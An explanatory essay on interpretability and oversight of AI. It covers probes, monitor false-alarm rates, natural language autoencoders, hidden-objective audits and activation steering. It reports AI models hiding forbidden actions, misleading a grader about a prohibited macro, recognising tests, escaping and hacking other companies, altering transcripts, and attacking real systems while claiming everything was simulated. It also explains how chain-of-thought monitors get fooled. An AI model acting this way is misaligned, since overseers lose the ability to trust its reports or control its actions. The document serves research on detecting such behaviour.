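The friend Remmelt was writing to suggested that a network might run something like a "preserve human freedom and flourishing" algorithm whatever inputs it received, and keep correcting any departures from that goal. Remmelt asked how anyone would design such a network. That would be a good question for a company proposing to build one, but Remmelt is claiming impossibility, and the lack of a design today doesn't establish that there will never be one.

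Forrest's summary of the argument also assumes what most needs proving, because one of its premises is that somebody has already shown that AGI will kill all humans through substrate-needs convergence. The summary gives no reason to believe this premise, and anyone who already believes it hardly needs a further argument about interpretability.

A weaker version of the claim is convincing. Inspecting one model before its release reveals little about what millions of copies will do to the world, or to one another, over several decades. Researchers would have to keep checking the models and monitor their effects on the world. Remmelt also worries that companies will use interpretability for "align-washing", as oil companies use green advertising. This could happen whether or not control is possible.

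### Partial understanding and gradual correction

People have made many technologies safe enough without fully understanding them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Hendrycks, who is sceptical of mechanistic interpretability, takes a similar view of AI. As Glitchwire's *Rethinking Mechanistic Interpretability in AI* summarises it, safety needs "leverage points" rather than total understanding.

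Yudkowsky and Soares don't demand total understanding either, but they object that people usually acquire partial understanding by surviving failures. Early submarines often crashed, flooded or exploded, and engineers learned from the wrecks. A bad drug can harm the people in a trial, but everyone else survives and can learn from the results. The comparison with aspirin is therefore a poor argument for building AI that could kill everyone, though it is a good one for building AI whose failures are limited.

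A better reply is that developers don't have to jump from harmless models to a superintelligence. They can make each model slightly more capable than the last, find out what goes wrong and correct it. But Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that many problems would not appear until AI was dangerous. His example was a model that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. He guessed that, among the problems of superintelligence, this one was typical in when it appears, in which case about half of them would first appear after it.

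Lindsey reported that models have since tried to cover up forbidden actions. These models were still far too weak to defeat humanity, which favours gradual correction, because researchers can study concealment in systems they can switch off. If Yudkowsky's guess about the other half is right, though, many more problems have yet to appear.

The escape of OpenAI's agents also supports both sides. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that agents began breaking loose within the company in May 2026, soon reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. People survived, investigated and learned from it. But OpenAI didn't disclose the problem until the end of July, and the public learned only in August that it was much worse than the first announcements implied. People might not have months to respond to a more capable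 system.

No test can fully reproduce the situation in which a model correctly concludes that it could overpower its developers. All earlier tests involve models that would fail if they tried, and a model that behaves well under those conditions might behave differently once it could succeed. Gradual correction works if researchers can predict, from weaker models or from a model's internals, what the model would do once it could overpower them. Nobody has shown that they can, and I know of no experiment that could safely settle the question.

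### Whether anyone could enforce a prohibition

Yudkowsky himself gave a strong argument against relying on a ban. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that people can't just "decide not to build AGI", because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If all the powerful developers held back, he argued, they would only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

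Remmelt thought this was too pessimistic. People share the same basic needs and a long evolutionary history, so he expected them to find cooperating easier than controlling alien machines forever. By 2025 MIRI was also hoping for a political solution, and Bensinger and colleagues wrote that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" could avert catastrophe. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's earlier view if the policy restricts chips and research everywhere, which would demand a great deal of governments.

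Leading technology companies didn't heed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking them to pause the development of powerful AI, as Greg Otto of the news site CyberScoop notes. A law would be harder to ignore, and the Sanders–Casar bill includes penalties of up to 20 years in prison. But the bill would bind only those within reach of American law, and Cappelletti reported in September 2026 that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

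Enforcement also requires some of the understanding that people lack. The bill defines superintelligence to include any system capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Inspectors would need to recognise such a system before anyone ran it, and perhaps before its training finished. If they couldn't, they would have to use a cruder limit, such as a cap on developers' computing power. A low cap would block some harmless systems, while a high one might miss a dangerous system that used computing power efficiently.

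Some people would rather slow development than stop it, and even a ban that some developers evaded might slow it. Delaying superintelligence by ten years would give interpretability researchers ten more years to work on the problem. But if only the careful developers obeyed the ban, the least careful ones would take the lead, much as Yudkowsky feared in 2022.

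## How well the tools detect hidden aims and misbehaviour

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to tell whether it is dangerous, and so would inspectors enforcing a ban. How much interpretability tools could help them depends on how often the tools find real problems and how often they raise false alarms. Both rates are hard to measure because nobody knows which models really hide their aims. So researchers mostly test the tools on things they can label, such as harmful requests from users, or on models in which they have planted an aim.

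### Probes and sparse autoencoders on the same task

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of sparse autoencoders and ordinary probes for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. They expected a probe to do well on examples similar to the labelled ones it had learned from. They thought the autoencoder might do better on unfamiliar examples, because a classifier built from a few recognisable features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

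The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 of a different kind. Some of the new prompts hid a harmful request inside a jailbreak that the classifiers had never seen. Others only looked harmful, such as those asking the model to repeat a nasty request in capital letters. The probe scored 0.999, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful prompt had a 99.9% chance of getting a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

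One possible reason is that autoencoders discard information. When the researchers trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations, its score on new prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05. Another possibility is that "harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might still have done worse. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right. They mention that Apollo Research also found probes better than autoencoders at detecting deceptive behaviour.

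The autoencoder also helped the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmless prompts from harmful ones seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only their harmless examples contained questions. They fixed this before training the probe, which would otherwise presumably have learned to detect question marks, so the probe's excellent score is partly due to the autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a separate study, found that simpler methods could expose such flaws about as well, and that adding autoencoders to a set of simple classifiers did not consistently improve results.

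Harmful intent is also easier for a probe to detect than a hidden aim, because the evidence is in the prompt and the model has no reason to conceal it.

### Ten bad transcripts in a million

A score of 0.999 sounds almost perfect, but it says little about how a monitor would cope with very rare misbehaviour. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000,000 transcripts are bad, and that a monitor catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

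true alerts = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alert in 1,050 is real. Making the monitor more sensitive would hardly help, because catching every bad transcript would add only half a real alert on average. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 105,000.

A monitor with a score of 0.999 could easily fall short of that. It would get this score if 0.1% of the harmless transcripts had higher readings than every bad one and the rest had lower readings than every bad one. A reviewer who started with the highest readings would then go through about 1,000 harmless transcripts before reaching the first bad one.

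Showing that a false-alarm rate is low enough also takes a lot of data. If a monitor raised no false alarms on 3,850 harmless prompts, a researcher could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 0.08%, which still allows nearly 800 false alarms per million harmless prompts. To show that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, the researcher would need about 300,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

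A much larger share of alerts is real when the fault is common. If 5% of transcripts were bad, the same monitor would produce 47,500 true alerts and 9,500 false ones, so five out of six would be real. This matters for Goodfire's probes for reward hacking, since models may cheat at tasks far more often than they attack anyone. A buyer should want someone other than Goodfire to measure the false-alarm rate, preferably on the buyer's own transcripts.

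Ten thousand false alerts would be too many if each one automatically stopped a customer's work, but a second AI model could review that many transcripts quite cheaply. In September 2026 Anthropic described a much larger search for cases where its models had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Those four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in every 1.3 million transcripts Claude reviewed.

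This search covered text, not activations. It shows that a developer can look for very rare events in an enormous record, but it doesn't show how many the search missed. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had left out some that also had internet access, and one of those contained the fourth incident.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A probe can only answer a question that somebody thought to ask. Natural language autoencoders are meant to find things nobody was looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one like this:

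1. They record an activation, h, from the model they want to study.
2. A second model, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it, at most about 500 tokens long.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original list of numbers. Call its attempt ĥ.
4. A program measures the squared distance between h and ĥ. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small one.

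They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gave an error of 4 and the reconstruction gave an error of 1, the FVE would be 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The autoencoders in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The error measure doesn't require the description to be in English, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early experiments, the text did become garbled while the FVE went up. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries of ordinary text, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" when the text broke off. They also added a penalty that helps keep the descriptions readable. To check for a code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated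 them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The summaries are also a weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their instructions to Claude are deliberately leading and introduce unknown biases. The verbaliser learns from the start to write plausible-sounding guesses about a model's thoughts, whether or not it can read them.

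### What the tool found in Claude

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model replied, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original languages. They looked for such examples and found them. This is one of the best results for any interpretability tool, because it led researchers to a cause they could confirm without the tool.

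In another case the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that, and a different tool, which traces how features affect one another, supported this. Deception also appeared in the descriptions, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, rather than that it had planned to deceive anyone. That seems reasonable, though a more suspicious reader could have concluded from the same descriptions that the model was lying.

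The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced a more worrying example. A programming task prohibited macros, a kind of shortcut. The model used one anyway and wrote in the program that it hadn't. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but the descriptions mentioned misleading a grader.

The most systematic results concern evaluation awareness. The researchers generated a description for each of 50 random tokens in a transcript, and counted the transcript as aware if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of the 16 evaluations they ran on Opus 4.6, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 26% on a popular coding benchmark and 16% on a test of whether the model would take destructive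 actions while coding. The rate was under 1% on real conversations that users had let Anthropic train on.

Nobody can check these figures against what the model really believed, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect its belief. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same when they made test prompts more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards thinking about tests and fell when they steered it away. This is good evidence that the tool measures something related to evaluation awareness, but it doesn't make 26% a reliable estimate. A transcript counts as aware if any one of 50 descriptions mentions a test, so small errors add up. If each description had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would be wrongly counted as aware. The tool can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In a scenario that tempted the model to blackmail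 an engineer, suspicion of a test appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own writing, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely came from the right part of a long answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a probe might work too, as might asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. Until somebody compares these methods, it's unclear how much of this result requires a tool that uses so much compute. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens of text, whereas a probe needs only a little arithmetic per token.

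### Finding an aim that researchers planted

For a test with a known answer, the researchers used a model from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues. The model is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to do whatever it thinks will score well with reward models, the automatic graders used in training. Marks's team first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and, more dangerously, an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor succeeds by discovering the common motive behind the odd behaviour.

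In earlier rounds of this exercise, the successful auditors relied on access to the training data. An automated auditor could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the invented study, but not with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for documents that revealed the hidden aim.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for a model's hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the agent found the motive in 12% to 15% of its attempts with a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders produced features for single quirks, such as chocolate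 in recipes, but not for the motive that connected them.

The improvement is large, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. If each attempt had a 12% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have a 72% chance of at least one success. The researchers could tell which report was right because they knew the answer, but in a real audit nobody would know which of the ten reports to believe.

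The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. At a layer just before the middle of the model, the descriptions mentioned reward models, but at a layer two-thirds of the way through, they named only individual quirks. An earlier study had shown which layer to choose, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no such guide. The autoencoder brought no benefit when the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training. In that setting, the agent often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately.

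The verbaliser could probably describe this planted motive more easily than a natural one, because the model had been trained on documents that named and explained its behaviour. The verbaliser started as a copy of that model, so it had learned from those documents too. An aim that emerged gradually from millions of rewarded answers might have no such description for the verbaliser to repeat.

### Invented explanations

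Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders often produced false statements about the input text, and that these didn't become rarer with training. For example, one description of activations from a text about Korean history named a royal chronicle that the text hadn't mentioned. General themes were right more often than specific details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

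Anyone can catch these mistakes by reading the input. False statements about the model's reasoning are more dangerous because there is no text to check them against. The researchers' rules of thumb may not work there either, since a wrong guess about a model's motives could also be general and recur from token to token. A description that mentions deception is a reason to investigate, but it is not enough to conclude that the model is deceptive.

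A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good explanation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version that received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens instead of one. On average, its descriptions copied a run of 11.2 tokens straight from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor trained on the last 12 tokens alone, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, against about 0.8 for the full tool. A verbaliser could therefore earn much of its reward by quoting, although the researchers found no sign that this was a major problem yet. As the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests, a description may identify an activation without revealing what the model is planning.

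Other interpretability tools can mislead in a more basic way, by finding patterns that are only chance. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because the neuroscientists had run so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 comparisons of pure noise will produce about 50 false discoveries.

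Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI research has the same problem. They gave the language model BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe on its activations still predicted better than chance whether a review was favourable. A random network scrambles the words but preserves information about them, so a probe can learn which scrambled words go with bad reviews. But a researcher who saw only the probe's accuracy might conclude that the network had learned to recognise sentiment.

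Sparse autoencoders can produce similar illusions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that, in many settings, autoencoders fitted to random networks got about the same interpretability scores as those fitted to trained networks.

The obvious safeguard is to repeat the analysis on a copy of the model with random weights and see whether the finding disappears. Méloux and colleagues recommend this but call it a very low bar. Another approach is to start from a known answer. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built artificial data whose true features they knew. A researcher could test a natural language autoencoder by feeding its verbaliser meaningless numbers and seeing whether it still wrote a convincing explanation.

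How much the dead salmon problem matters depends on what the tool is used for. If a probe reliably catches harmful requests, a company may not care whether it detects the model's understanding or just the words in the prompt. But the difference matters for a claim that a model *intends* to deceive, because the words in the prompt are not evidence of intent.

### Why written reasoning is becoming less informative

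The tools' weaknesses would matter less if developers could always read a model's chain of thought instead. In OpenAI's tests, models that wrote longer chains were easier to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a conference paper on the same work, concludes that leading models can generally be monitored, though not perfectly.

The changes Lindsey describes in Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra have weakened that conclusion. The rigged calculator is a small example of unwritten reasoning. Opus 4.6 worked out 491 internally, and someone who read only its answer would not have known that it had rejected the calculator's result.

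Developers could also make written reasoning less useful for monitoring, for reasons unrelated to safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could make it impossible to monitor models this way. For instance, shorter reasoning costs less, and a developer who rewarded a model for brevity might train it to leave out steps that a monitor needed.

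A model's written reasoning can also be long and readable but still wrong. In the worst of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was told that its cybersecurity exercise had no internet access. A setup mistake had connected it to the internet, and it attacked real systems. It repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated, despite clear evidence to the contrary. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript, they were much more likely to recognise it as real.

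Anthropic then tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incident. The monitors that looked for sabotage and recklessness in the chain of thought would have missed it because, after reading the model's reasoning, they also concluded that nothing was real. The cyber classifiers included with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the attack. So a monitor that reads more isn't always better, since the model's excuses can mislead it. But Anthropic's later models did better than Mythos 5 on a test for this kind of biased reasoning, so this problem may not grow with capability.

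*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examines the wider trend and considers how AI systems could become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026). According to AISI, the report draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts, so much of it is informed forecasting rather than measurement. The comparisons between particular models are more direct evidence, but they cover only a few generations.

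### The evidence after two incidents

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the investigators relied mainly on transcripts, some of which the agents had altered. They could establish a good deal about what the agents had done and written, but they apparently had no evidence from activations to check whether the writing reflected the agents' real reasons.

The second incident happened at AISI the same month, during a test of models' cybersecurity skills. AISI deliberately runs such tests with internet access on and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to compromise a real software project.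 AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

In August the institute did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed that it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", The Record reported. A model that mistakes real people for fictional characters has a different fault from one that knowingly attacks real people.

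AISI then recreated the exercise in a simulation and varied it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI reported in October that telling the model the target was a real person unconnected with the test didn't lower the rate of attacks. So the belief that everything was simulated probably didn't cause the attacks. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

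The researchers learned this from behaviour and written reasoning, by running the same situation many times with one detail changed. The method is limited because the recreated exercise really was a simulation, and a model could correctly recognise it as one. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so it's hard to know how much they had improved.

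Anthropic examined activations when it investigated its own four incidents. For Mythos 5, they "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. Anthropic drew firmer conclusions from rerunning the transcript with altered evidence. In July, it had said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, it regretted making such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model had written. This shows why evidence independent of the model's writing would be valuable, but the activations contributed only a little to the correction.

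In both incidents, investigators were also limited by what they could access. A company with a model's weights can rerun a transcript and record every activation, but an outside body may have only the text unless the developer agrees to provide more. Without access to the activations, outside investigators can't benefit from better tools for reading them.

### Planted faults, natural faults and more capable systems

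The planted-motive experiment shows that a tool can find an aim without access to the data that caused it, but usually fails. When faults arose naturally, the tools have been more useful for explaining them than for giving early warning. Before anyone read the descriptions, people could already see that Claude was answering in Russian, and automated behavioural tests had caught it ignoring its calculator. Evaluation awareness is an important exception, because the descriptions revealed it when the model had not mentioned it in writing. But Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits, which routinely included interpretability by then, did not reveal that Mythos 5 could misbehave so severely.

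A behavioural test did give such a warning about a different model. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it in simulated cybersecurity exercises. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI knew what to look for because the summer's incidents had already happened. Interpretability should be most useful for faults that nobody has seen yet, but there is the least evidence that it can detect those.

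There is almost no direct evidence of how well the tools work on systems more capable than their overseers. In the auditing exercise, Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller and much older model, so the auditor was more capable than its target, the reverse of the case people worry about. Researchers could test something closer to that case by planting an aim in a strong model, asking weaker models to find it with and without interpretability tools, and repeating the exercise with larger gaps in capability.

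Natural language autoencoders might cope with such a gap better than human readers, because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, so a more capable model has a more capable verbaliser. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the verbaliser may describe an activation honestly even when the original model would lie, since training rewards it for including as much information as possible. They also warn that a model may be unable to put some of its information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor. If the same were true of a dangerous aim, a more capable verbaliser could write a longer and more convincing description that still omitted the aim.

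## How well editing a model's internals changes its behaviour

A developer who found a dangerous aim in a model would still have to address it, and one option is steering. Golden Gate Claude showed that steering can change a model's behaviour a lot, but not how precise those changes can be. An edit meant as a safeguard has to change one behaviour without disturbing the others, even in situations nobody tested.

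### Finding a direction and choosing its strength

Most steering directions come from contrasting examples. A researcher who wants to make a model more honest collects honest and dishonest answers, records the activations for each, and subtracts one average from the other. Suppose a model had only three numbers in its list, and that honest answers averaged (2, 1, 4) and dishonest ones (2, 3, 1). The direction would be v = (0, −2, 3). To steer the model, the researcher adds some multiple of v to each activation h:

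h′ = h + αv

With α = 0.5, an activation of (1, 2, 2) becomes (1, 1, 3.5).

The method doesn't determine how large α should be, so researchers usually try several values. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tried 14 strengths on ten instructions for each concept. They chose the best strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half, because scoring it on the instructions used to choose it would overstate how well it works.

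Strong edits do damage partly because a direction usually captures more than the intended concept. If the honest examples also happened to be shorter, raising α would make the model terser as well as more honest. *Why Steering Works* (2026) suggests that damage also occurs because activations settle during training into a typical region that the model handles stably, and the further steering pushes an activation outside that region, the less well later layers process it. Wu and colleagues found that every steering method they tested made models worse at following instructions at higher strengths. At earlier layers, very strong edits even reduced the presence of the concept they were supposed to add.

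### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench is a benchmark from a mainly Stanford group that included Potts. It covers 500 concepts in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The researchers generated 144 examples for each concept, half of which contained it, and used them to find directions. They then gave the models ordinary instructions and tried to make them work the concept into their answers. Another AI model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

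score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the score zero. The benchmark also measured how well most of the methods detected a concept, on the same scale as the 0.999 that Smith's team reported for its probe.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
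| Best fine-tuning method | 0.741 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a steering method the researchers invented | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Prompting scored much higher on the larger model, at 1.07 compared with about 0.7 on the smaller one, while the difference between averages scored no higher. That isn't encouraging for steering much larger models.

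Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly defended sparse autoencoders. They suspected that the features had poor labels, so they relabelled them using the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, the question-and-answer network. With better labels and a strength chosen for each feature, the autoencoders came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that had scored 0.615 in the original study, but still didn't match prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering an exercise in "controlled damage" and consider it more useful in research, where it can confirm that a feature's effect matches its label, than in a product.

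AxBench also points out that prompting has an unfair advantage, because developers train models to follow instructions. This matters more for safety than for the benchmark, because a model with a hidden aim might ignore an instruction to drop it, while a model asked to mention baseball has no reason to resist. Steering doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. AxBench therefore shows that prompting is better for ordinary requests, but leaves open which method would work better on a model that was trying to resist.

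### Persona vectors and their successors

Character traits are closer than topics to what a safety team wants to control. In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes the procedure for finding them. The researcher gives the model one set of standing instructions that encourages the trait and another that just encourages helpfulness. The researcher then collects answers under both, discards unsuitable ones, and takes the difference between the two sets' average activations at every layer. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the whole procedure can run automatically from a written description of the trait.

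Researchers can use a persona vector to monitor a trait, by measuring how far a model's activations lie along it, or to shift the trait through steering. Both uses matter because training a model on something narrow can change its whole character. GPT-4o, for example, became misaligned on unrelated subjects after researchers trained it on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that persona vectors predicted and controlled personality changes caused by narrow training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes this finding as the clearest evidence of its kind, but notes that steering against a trait at a single layer doesn't always stop a model from acquiring it.

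Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait, such as flattery, during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. If the vector already supplies the flattery that the training examples call for, training should build less of it into the weights. This differs from rewarding the model for satisfying a detector, which raises other problems. They favoured the method because it preserved scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

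Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether this steering also preserved refusals. They fine-tuned three open models on data that encouraged them to hallucinate, or make things up, while steering at strengths from 0 to 3. At full strength, the success rate of attacks on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in one model, from 91.2% to 6.3% in another and from 61.0% to 22.0% in the third. Hallucination changed far less. Most of the shift in refusals happened while the models still scored above 96% for hallucination, and even at full strength they scored at least 70%. MMLU scores moved by no more than 2.1 points in any series of tests and the answers stayed coherent, so someone running only the usual checks would have missed the edit's largest effect.

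In this case the side effect was welcome, though it may only have reversed damage from fine-tuning. Steering against sycophancy had more mixed results. In the largest model, one safety benchmark showed no net change and a second improved from 67% to 61%, but on a third, the model complied with 59% of unsafe requests, up from 42%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

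Directions can last through training, but their effects can change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in the training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, still steered the finished version. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, however, it found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training. A developer who relied on an edit would therefore have to test it again after every update.

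*The Assistant Axis* (2026) extends the idea from single traits to the model's whole character. The researchers asked three open models to play hundreds of roles and found a direction that separates the models' usual helpful manner from characters such as hermits and ghosts. They then tried 1,100 prompts that told the models to play someone willing to help with harmful requests. These prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Steering the models towards their usual manner significantly reduced harmful answers, and in most cases they still engaged with the question but gave a harmless reply.

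A constant push like this also affects conversations where nothing is wrong. The paper therefore introduces activation capping, which changes the activations only when the reading along the axis falls below a set level, τ. If τ is 5, the method raises a reading of 3 by 2 and leaves a reading of 7 unchanged. This should cause fewer side effects, but the axis measures distance from the usual character, not harmfulness. The "angel" and "demon" characters lie about equally far along it, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

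### How many other behaviours change

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects far more widely. The researchers steered around 50 behaviours in each of three small open models and scored the answers on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others significantly, or between a third and a half of those tested. Most of these side effects were modest, with a median change of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for steering in random directions.

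The side effects were also hard to predict. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Researchers sometimes check whether a steering direction is safe by measuring how similar it is to the direction for refusal. Ong and colleagues found that low similarity was no evidence of safety. Their own method estimates how an edit will spread through the layers. In 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged, it correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease. That could help a developer decide what to test first, but it isn't accurate enough to replace the tests.

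A developer could also decide in advance how much damage is acceptable. Raj (2026) did this in *How Far Can You Steer?* for seven behaviours in four models, steering each behaviour both up and down, for a total of 56 combinations. For each, Raj chose the edit with the largest effect that stayed within a limit on lost accuracy in three standard tests, then tried it on new questions without further adjustment. With a limit of one percentage point, only 24 combinations had a usable edit, and nine of those both worked and stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a limit of three points, 55 had a usable edit, and 40 of those passed on the new questions. The intended effects carried over well to the new questions, averaging about 12 percentage points, so the main obstacle was damage to other abilities.

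Edits within the three-point limit did more damage to abilities it didn't cover. Accuracy on school maths problems fell by about ten points on average, though the test had only 64 questions and most of the individual declines could have been chance. The edits also worked less reliably when the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two answers. Sycophancy still went up or down as intended, but hallucination rose slightly whichever way Raj steered it.

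### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment that used steering to study the model rather than improve it. Researchers chose 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness and steered against each one. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest effect they could without garbling the text.

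In the 100 scenarios designed to tempt the model, every edit made it mention tests less often, but only some edits raised the rate of misbehaviour above zero, to at most 8–9%. Edits using ten random features produced no misbehaviour, but their strength was matched only to that of the chosen autoencoder features, so they are a less exact control for the edits based on prompt pairs.

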